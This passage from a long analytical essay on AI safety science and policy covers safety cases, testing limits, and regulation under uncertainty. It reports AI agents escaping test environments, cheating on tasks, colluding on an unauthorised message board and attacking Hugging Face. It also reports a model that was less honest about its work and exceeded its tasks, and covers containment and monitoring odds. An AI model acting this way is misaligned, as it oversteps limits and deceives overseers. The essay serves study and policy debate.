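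Verification has further limits in AI safety. A machine-checked proof shows only that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions. If an AI proved that a new model was "honest", the proof would be only as good as its definition of honesty, and somebody would have to understand that definition to judge whether it was right. Writing such definitions is close to the conceptual work that Soares thinks is serial. Most findings about AI systems are claims about how a model behaves, not theorems. Researchers usually verify them by running more tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

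Relying on AI could also reduce the number of people able to check its work. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which programmers learned a new software library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding faults, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want young researchers to do the main steps of research themselves until they are competent, even if AI could do them better. This would slow research now, but without it there might be nobody able to check AI's work later.

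Heidari and Mohseni also propose that papers state whether anyone can explain an AI's result, and that anyone who bases an argument on an unexplained result disclose this. People couldn't understand everything, but they would know where the gaps were. Heidari and Mohseni would work first on the findings that many others depend on, and on those whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse. A method that a company relies on when deciding to let one AI model train the next fits both descriptions, since a mistake in it could affect every later model.

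## Safety work without a theory of the system

People often learn to use a treatment safely long before anyone can explain how it works. If AI is similar, developers could make a system safe enough by testing it, correcting what goes wrong and using it only in the conditions they tested. General anaesthesia is probably the best example for this view.

In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave a patient ether for an operation in front of an audience of doctors. Other hospitals soon copied him, and some patients died. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died within minutes of breathing chloroform so that a doctor could remove a toenail. The London doctor John Snow couldn't explain why either drug made people unconscious, but he responded to the deaths by measuring how much vapour patients were breathing. He built inhalers that controlled the dose, and he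 collected reports of 50 deaths under chloroform to see what they had in common.

Later doctors carried on in the same way. In the 1960s they began to compare anaesthetics by the concentration at which half of patients don't move when the surgeon cuts. About 1.3 times that concentration keeps roughly 95% of patients still. In the 1980s hospitals started monitoring patients' blood oxygen throughout operations. A study of ten American hospitals around 1950 found that anaesthesia contributed to about one death in every 1,560 operations, while recent estimates for rich countries are nearer one in 100,000. The studies count deaths differently, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is very large.

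Anaesthetists did have some theory, though. They knew that people die without oxygen and how the lungs and heart deliver it, and much of the improvement came from protecting patients' breathing. AI developers have comparable knowledge of computer security, which helps them contain a model, but they know much less about what the model will try to do.

### From testing to revision

The approach starts with tests of behaviour, and simple statistics limits what those can show. If a model fails at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

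p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but a model that does a million tasks a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

A study of about 850,000 American operations estimated that halothane, an anaesthetic introduced in 1956, caused fatal liver damage in roughly one patient in 35,000. A trial with 1,000 patients would have had a 97% chance of including no such deaths. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who worries that an AI model might similarly turn against people too rarely for tests to reveal it, but often enough that it would happen in real use.

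The next step is to limit a system to the uses it was tested for, which is hard with AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *We have no science of safe AI* that traditional safety standards suit products with a particular purpose, whereas one AI model can work in many high-stakes settings at once. Developers can still limit what a model can access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes its most capable models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access.

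Developers also need a margin between the conditions they tested and the conditions they allow. An engineer can design a bridge to hold several times its expected load. Similarly, an AI company could stop relying on a safeguard well before its models become able to defeat it. But the company would have to guess the size of the margin, because nobody has a reliable unit for measuring how well a safeguard holds up against a model.

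Margins can fail, so developers add safeguards that work in different ways, watch for failures, and revise the system when they find one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. The company had given some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it. On one task it spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment, then posted its results publicly, despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

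OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and it added a monitor that checks whole series of actions, because each action could look harmless by itself. In replays of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

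This is what the approach should look like when it works. But on 20 July 2026, the day it published the account, OpenAI discovered that some of its other agents had broken into another company.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines the tests, limits and safeguards into an argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

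The argument begins with a main claim, such as "this training run will not let a model damage computers outside the company". The developer then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to break out | Tests, and records of earlier runs | The model recognises the tests |
| If it tries, it usually fails | Strong models have attacked the test environment and failed | An unknown flaw in the software |
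| If it gets out, somebody stops it in time | Practice emergencies | Staff ignore an alert |

Writing the argument out shows which assumptions it depends on. The chance of harm is

chance that it tries × chance that it gets out if it tries × chance that nobody stops it if it gets out

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model tries to break out, a 1% chance that it gets past containment if it tries, and a 1% chance that monitoring then misses it. The chance of all three is one in a million. But a model that tries to break out may also be unusually good at breaking out and hiding it. If its chance of getting past containment is 10% and its chance of escaping notice is 50%, the result is one in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. A company that measured its containment and monitoring on ordinary models could easily underestimate the risk in this way.

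*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make for a model's safety: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to argue because it needs only tests of what a model can do. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned its research on safety cases, it thought such tests were enough for the risk of irreversible loss of control, but that much more capable models would need other evidence. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to rely on inability alone.

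Safety cases can also give people false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI company has an even stronger temptation to conclude that its system is safe, since every delay could help its competitors.

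### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

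The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that a model can't alter. A training run should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time. The software that scores a model's work should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing.

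The proposal also tries to counter the temptation to approve everything. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another employee has to write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI would count this in performance reviews. If somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

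The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not how employees or customers use the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls them a good list that would greatly improve current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known dangers can leave out an important one. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems sensible, because the attempt is evidence against the claim that the model rarely tries.

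Outsiders can check such arguments more credibly than the company can. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether tests or internal use show them doing so, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

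The veto and the written dissent also depend on employees being willing to use them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, though this is one side of a dispute.

### The first-try objection

The strongest critics of testing and correction are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development at the point where a system, or a group of systems, becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers have to develop and test their methods before that point, but the methods have to work after it. Anaesthetists could learn from Hannah Greener's death and treat the next patient differently,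 but if a method fails on a system that can kill everyone, nobody will be left to improve it.

More realistic tests don't fully solve this. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as dictator of a country. He knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour reveals little. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, but this would work only on a system too weak to tell a fake opportunity from a real one.

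They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but say that this takes strong predictive theories. Even a good theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for two centuries, yet it would have failed for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as an error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator who refused to approve the flight because of Mercury's orbit would have been right, even though the objection would have seemed absurd at the time.

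In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the *Titan* submersible to argue that warnings don't help people who can't interpret them. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors and said they would reveal any weakness in time. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull collapsed, killing all five people aboard. With a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, the company might have known which reading meant it had to stop.

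The *Titan* example is less one-sided than they suggest. OceanGate's director of marine operations had warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, and the company fired him. Experts therefore knew enough to object without a complete theory, and the company could have acted on the warning.

The argument depends most on whether the change from systems whose failures people can survive to systems whose failures they can't is sharp. If abilities grow gradually, developers might see many increasingly serious partial failures first and improve their methods along the way. If a system could go from manageable to overwhelming within one training run, or hide its abilities until it was strong enough, earlier successes would be much weaker evidence that a method will keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even gradual progress leads to a first system whose failure people couldn't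 survive. That is true, but a method that worked on the last safe system is more likely to work on the first dangerous one if the two are similar.

### The empiricist reply

The best-known statement of the opposite view is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argues that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. People who reason about AI without experiments may spend years on problems that never arise and miss those that do. Researchers also need access to advanced models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models.

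Anthropic did not claim this would certainly work. It described an optimistic scenario, in which existing methods are nearly enough; an intermediate one, in which safety takes a major effort; and a pessimistic one, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. It planned to develop safety methods and ways of checking them at the same time. If the methods failed, the evidence could help persuade governments and companies to stop.

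It also conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. Bayes' theorem shows why this is a problem. Suppose a model is certain to behave well in a test if the developer's methods will carry over to powerful systems, and 95% likely to behave well if they won't. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. Twenty independent such results would multiply the odds of the optimistic view by less than three, and the results aren't independent if they all come from systems too weak to do great harm.

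Anthropic said developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't. This is reasonable but hard to act on without knowing what evidence would be enough. Researchers could get better evidence by predicting how a method will perform on the next generation of models before anyone trains them. A run of correct predictions would be informative because the predictions would probably fail if the method worked only by accident.

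OpenAI's later statements combine confidence in testing with similar concessions. In July it argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. By November it said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a capability threshold. The two also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

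OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, which means its predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity, like loss, is fairly easy to forecast but a poor predictor of particular dangers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

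### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks. To find out what they could do at their best, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. The agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

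OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains much of how this happened. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason for longest tended to try riskier things. Many had already found the answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring software would reject them. They continued the attack largely to learn how the scoring worked, and gained nothing by it.

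The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because it recognised that the action it was considering was unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, Ajeya Cotra and a colleague from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, from which they could reconstruct what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave.

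Nobody has explained as clearly why training produced agents like these. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model and that training then rewarded it, but says only that this "may have contributed" to the behaviour. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. This is plausible but hard to confirm without repeating the training under different conditions.

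The outside investigators also had a narrow task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using such boards since May. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. In a post archived by The Code, a writer who was apparently one of the investigators thinks they got a good overall picture but expects such inquiries to become harder. They had used AI to help with the analysis and had no strong reason to think it would sabotage their work, but future investigators might not be able to assume it won't.

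Supporters of testing and correction can cite the OpenAI incident, in which people stopped the agents and the damage was limited. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate may be optimistic because the investigators already knew what behaviour to look for. Both results suggest that practical safeguards can help a lot even when nobody fully understands the model.

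The incident also supports part of the *Titan* comparison. An OpenAI team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Better theory might have helped staff recognise the danger, but someone also needed to pass on what the company already knew and turn on its existing monitors.

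The incident provides little direct evidence about the first-try objection, because these agents could not do irreversible harm. It does show that a company can misjudge whether a test environment is safe to fail in. Testing a model with its safeguards off is useful only if the containment holds, and a mistake about containment does more harm when the model is more capable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September, after tests revealed a problem. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to go beyond its task without asking the user, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

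This is a success for testing. OpenAI didn't need a theory of deception to see that the new model was more deceptive than the old one, and it gave up a commercial release because of the results. The tests covered ordinary failures of honesty that people can observe and compare between versions, and testing should work best on failures like these.

But the case also shows how little control developers have over what training produces. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra, and its next version came out less honest. Jain's reported comments describe the symptoms without giving a cause. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, which creates another risk. Suppose each new version has the same hidden fault, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing the tests anyway. After five versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

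1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Further training may well repair the fault, in which case this calculation doesn't apply. But a passing score would look the same whether or not the fault had been repaired, so it would help to keep some tests out of training, as with Amodei's "MRI for AI". It would help more to find out why GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest, because OpenAI could then check whether the cause was still present in the next version.

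## Making policy before the evidence is settled

OpenAI could cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own staff had seen the test results. Governments have to write rules for every developer, usually without seeing such results, and those rules have to suit models that nobody has trained yet. They can act on the weak evidence they have or wait for better evidence and risk getting it after the harm has happened.

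### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

Gaps in the science are only part of the reason governments make AI policy before the evidence is settled. Developers know which data they used and which safety problems came up during training, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing as they have since 2020, the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Major laws also take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Governments could get some of the missing evidence without waiting for new discoveries by legally requiring companies to share what they already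 know.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma and adds that governments know little about the remedies either. The panel's 40 scientists counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. They still call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because researchers can build harder tests, look inside models and monitor them after release. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said in the United Nations' announcement (2026) that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable.

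The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio led both and the UN panel cites the earlier report when describing the dilemma. Neither report recommends a policy, so people who accept the dilemma can still disagree about what to do.

### The case for strong evidence first

In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They warned that major laws passed without that evidence could do more harm than good. They were writing during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass casualties and similar disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the paper was published, saying that regulation had to rest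 on empirical evidence and science.

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If 20 out of 100 criminals would succeed at some fraud using a search engine and 22 would succeed using AI, the marginal risk is two successful frauds, not 22. If lawmakers blamed AI for all 22, they would mostly be regulating it for frauds that would succeed without it.

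They asked for more transparency from developers, an early warning system, and a blueprint matching possible events to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier might still agree on what to do if it does. The blueprint is probably their best idea, because it commits both sides before either knows who is right. By July 2025 most of the group, joined by some new colleagues, were putting more weight on policies that produce evidence, such as legal protection for outsiders who attack a model to find its flaws. They also favoured defences that would be useful even if AI added little danger, such as more secure software.

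Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, has also criticized the probability estimates used to justify stronger measures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and some other risks can be calculated from a well-tested theory. An AI catastrophe has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can judge rare events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for forecasters with excellent records was 0.38%. Months of exchanging arguments hardly brought the two groups' estimates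 closer.

But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is small, or that restrictions would make it worse. A government that does nothing has also made a judgement about the risk, even if it never states an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates. That is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest cases, in which a rule would be wasteful if the risk were small and essential if it were large.

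### How a high standard can favour inaction

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence will make governments neglect certain risks, because the available evidence isn't a fair sample of the dangers. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and it is much easier to detect a model insulting a group of people than to detect subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group. Evidence also tends to look reassuring until a disaster happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

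Companies can also withhold evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If governments act only on strong evidence, a company may be better off not collecting any.

Casper and colleagues also see calls to wait for more evidence as an old tactic. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies, had industry affiliations that it didn't list. The statement later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

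Readers should have been told about those affiliations, but the affiliations don't show that the argument is wrong. Demanding more evidence about smoking was unreasonable in 1965 because the evidence was already strong, whereas the evidence about AI catastrophes is thin. It is fairer to ask whether people who want more evidence say what would persuade them and support collecting it. Bommasani and colleagues do reasonably well on both counts, though Casper and colleagues find the milestones in Bommasani's proposal too vague to be useful. One milestone was a classification of AI risks, and a large classification already existed.

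*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) finds little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, at least through public comments alone. The study used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study did not cover lobbying or research funding. It also did not cover evidence that companies chose not to submit, which is the problem Casper and colleagues care about most.

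Tran and colleagues also found that the cited research was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which researchers publish before peer review. A regulator that accepted only peer-reviewed work would exclude about half of this research, probably including much of the newest.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration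 of advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Some developers will object that these rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to do. A more practical problem is that somebody has to understand the reports, and the United Nations panel warns that even most rich countries' governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

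The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want more disclosure, and Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The camps disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes costly limits.

### Precaution and post-normal science

Supporters of precaution would act on less evidence. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that if serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle is fairly mild, since the measures must still be cost-effective. A stronger version requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they use it. Nobody can yet prove this about the most capable AI systems, so the stronger version would in effect ban them until the science matures.

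Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz offered a more general account in the early 1990s. They used the term "post-normal science", chosen to contrast with Kuhn's "normal science", for work on problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

Funtowicz and Ravetz classify problems by how uncertain they are and how much is at stake in the decision. When both are low, as when an engineer tests whether steel meets a standard, ordinary applied science is enough. When either is moderate, people also need professional judgement, such as a surgeon's. When either is very high, Funtowicz and Ravetz think experts shouldn't judge the evidence alone. They would include the people the decision affects and consider local knowledge and leaked documents along with published studies.

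Advanced AI fits this description well. Ordinary users discovered Bing Chat's threats, for example, so a government that listened only to specialists could have missed them. Values also influence which research people notice, and telling politicians to follow the science won't help much if they read different studies. Tran and colleagues cite a finding that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with opposing US parties have only 5% of the papers they cite in common.

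But having more people judge the evidence doesn't supply missing facts. Users can report what a model has done to them, but they have no special insight into whether a future model would escape human control. A wider discussion could also give more influence to whoever has the most money or the loudest supporters. Funtowicz and Ravetz's account is more useful for deciding who should choose between risks than for estimating how large those risks are.

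Precautions against one risk can create another. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity became more expensive. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that the additional deaths from cold outnumbered those from the accident. AI rules could cause similar harm. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. If regulators had demanded proof that it was safe in every respect before allowing it, some of those people might have gone blind.

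### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule would cost 10 for a year, in billions of dollars or any other unit. The harm it is meant to prevent would cost 500, and the rule would halve the probability of that harm. If p is the probability without the rule, the expected costs are

without the rule: 500 × p

with the rule: 10 + 250 × p

The rule is worth having if the second total is smaller, which happens when p is more than 10 ÷ 250, or 4%. At 2%, doing nothing costs 10 and the rule costs 15. At 10%, doing nothing costs 50 and the rule costs 35. In general,

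break-even probability = cost of the rule ÷ (share of the risk it removes × cost of the harm)

Researchers can't determine whether the probability of a major AI disaster next year is above or below 4%, or whether the rule would halve it. If the rule removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 20%. So even a government that knew the exact probability of a disaster couldn't tell whether its rule was worth the cost without also knowing how much the rule reduced the risk. That is a problem because the UN panel found that the effects of governance instruments are rarely measured.

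The calculation is still useful, because a government doesn't need to know p exactly. If every credible estimate were between 10% and 30%, the decision would be the same whichever one was right. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%, which one was right would matter a great deal, and the government should be willing to pay for research that narrowed the range.

The method works badly for the most extreme harms, where Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest. If the harm were five million instead of 500, the break-even probability would be 0.0004%. No forecaster can tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller, so almost any frightening story could justify the rule. But in another story the rule itself could cause the catastrophe, perhaps by letting a more reckless country take the lead, and the same calculation would then justify rejecting the rule.

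### Keeping options open

The calculation above ignores what the government could learn during the year. Suppose the annual probability of harm is either 1% or 10%, the two are equally likely, and a year's research will show which is right. At 10% the rule prevents an expected loss of 25 and costs 10, a gain of 15 each year. At 1% it prevents only 2.5, so it loses 7.5. On average it gains 3.75. Over two years the government has these choices:

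| Plan | Expected gain in year 1 | Expected gain in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a rule that can't be repealed | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Wait for the research, then decide | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pass the rule now and repeal it if the risk is low | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 |

The first two plans tie only because of the particular numbers used, but the last plan has a more general advantage, since a government that can change its mind gets the protection now and the benefit of the research later. Without the research, the government could do no better than 7.5, so a reporting requirement that made the research possible would be worth up to 3.75 to it.

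People have an extra reason to delay a choice if they can't undo it and expect to learn more. Economists have known this since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions to build on wild land. In AI, the principle applies to developers as well as lawmakers. Bengio and colleagues note that a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, and that other people can remove the model's safeguards.

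Laws can be almost as hard to recall. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the law became stricter without anyone amending it. Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996. The rest of the rule remains, and in January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of a red dye that causes cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the dye doesn't cause cancer in people in the same way. An AI law tied to this year's tests could go wrong in a similar way, and probably sooner.

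The treaty on the ozone layer is a better model, because it let governments act early and adjust the policy as they learned more. In September 1987, months before the expert report that confirmed the damage, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main gases responsible. They also agreed to review the science at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, in 1990 they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought its date forward. They had advantages that AI regulators lack, since they knew exactly which gases to measure and chemical companies could develop substitutes.

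### How much science each kind of rule needs

Some rules need much less science than others:

| Kind of rule | What lawmakers need to know | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Which companies to ask, and roughly what could go wrong | California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 |
| Independent audits | What a competent inspection would check | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties |
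| Capability thresholds | How to measure a dangerous ability, and when existing safeguards stop being enough | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary, and rewritten in February 2026 |
| Bans | That the harm outweighs everything people would give up | Prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act | Law since February 2025 |

### Disclosure and incident reporting

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 statement, was one of the group's leaders. The group recommended greater transparency, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of that advice. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest companies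 must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model has to be, so legislators didn't need a theory of safety to write it. If its threshold is in the wrong place, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork and others will escape it. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but they defend using it to set such thresholds because they think a mistake does negligible harm when the only duty is to register or report.

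Incident reports are hard to interpret, though. A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. If one company reports ten incidents and another reports two, the first may have better monitoring. Aviation has reduced this problem by making it safer to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, and regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI regulator that punished every reported incident would soon receive fewer reports, whether or not there were fewer incidents.

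### Independent audits

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, such as running its planned tests and responding to alerts. This requires access and competence but little new science. Judging whether the model is safe enough is much harder, because the auditor needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Inspectors under the American boiler law of 1838 had the same difficulty.

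The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to have independent outside experts evaluate those models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties that the code helps companies meet have been legally binding since August 2025.

Missing standards have already delayed another part of EU law. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems in high-risk areas such as recruitment and medical devices, and companies were due to start meeting them in August 2026. The technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready, so lawmakers postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until standards exist, auditors can do little more than check a company's work against its own promises. Bengio and colleagues add that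 when a developer decides the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established mechanism for checking that decision before release.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

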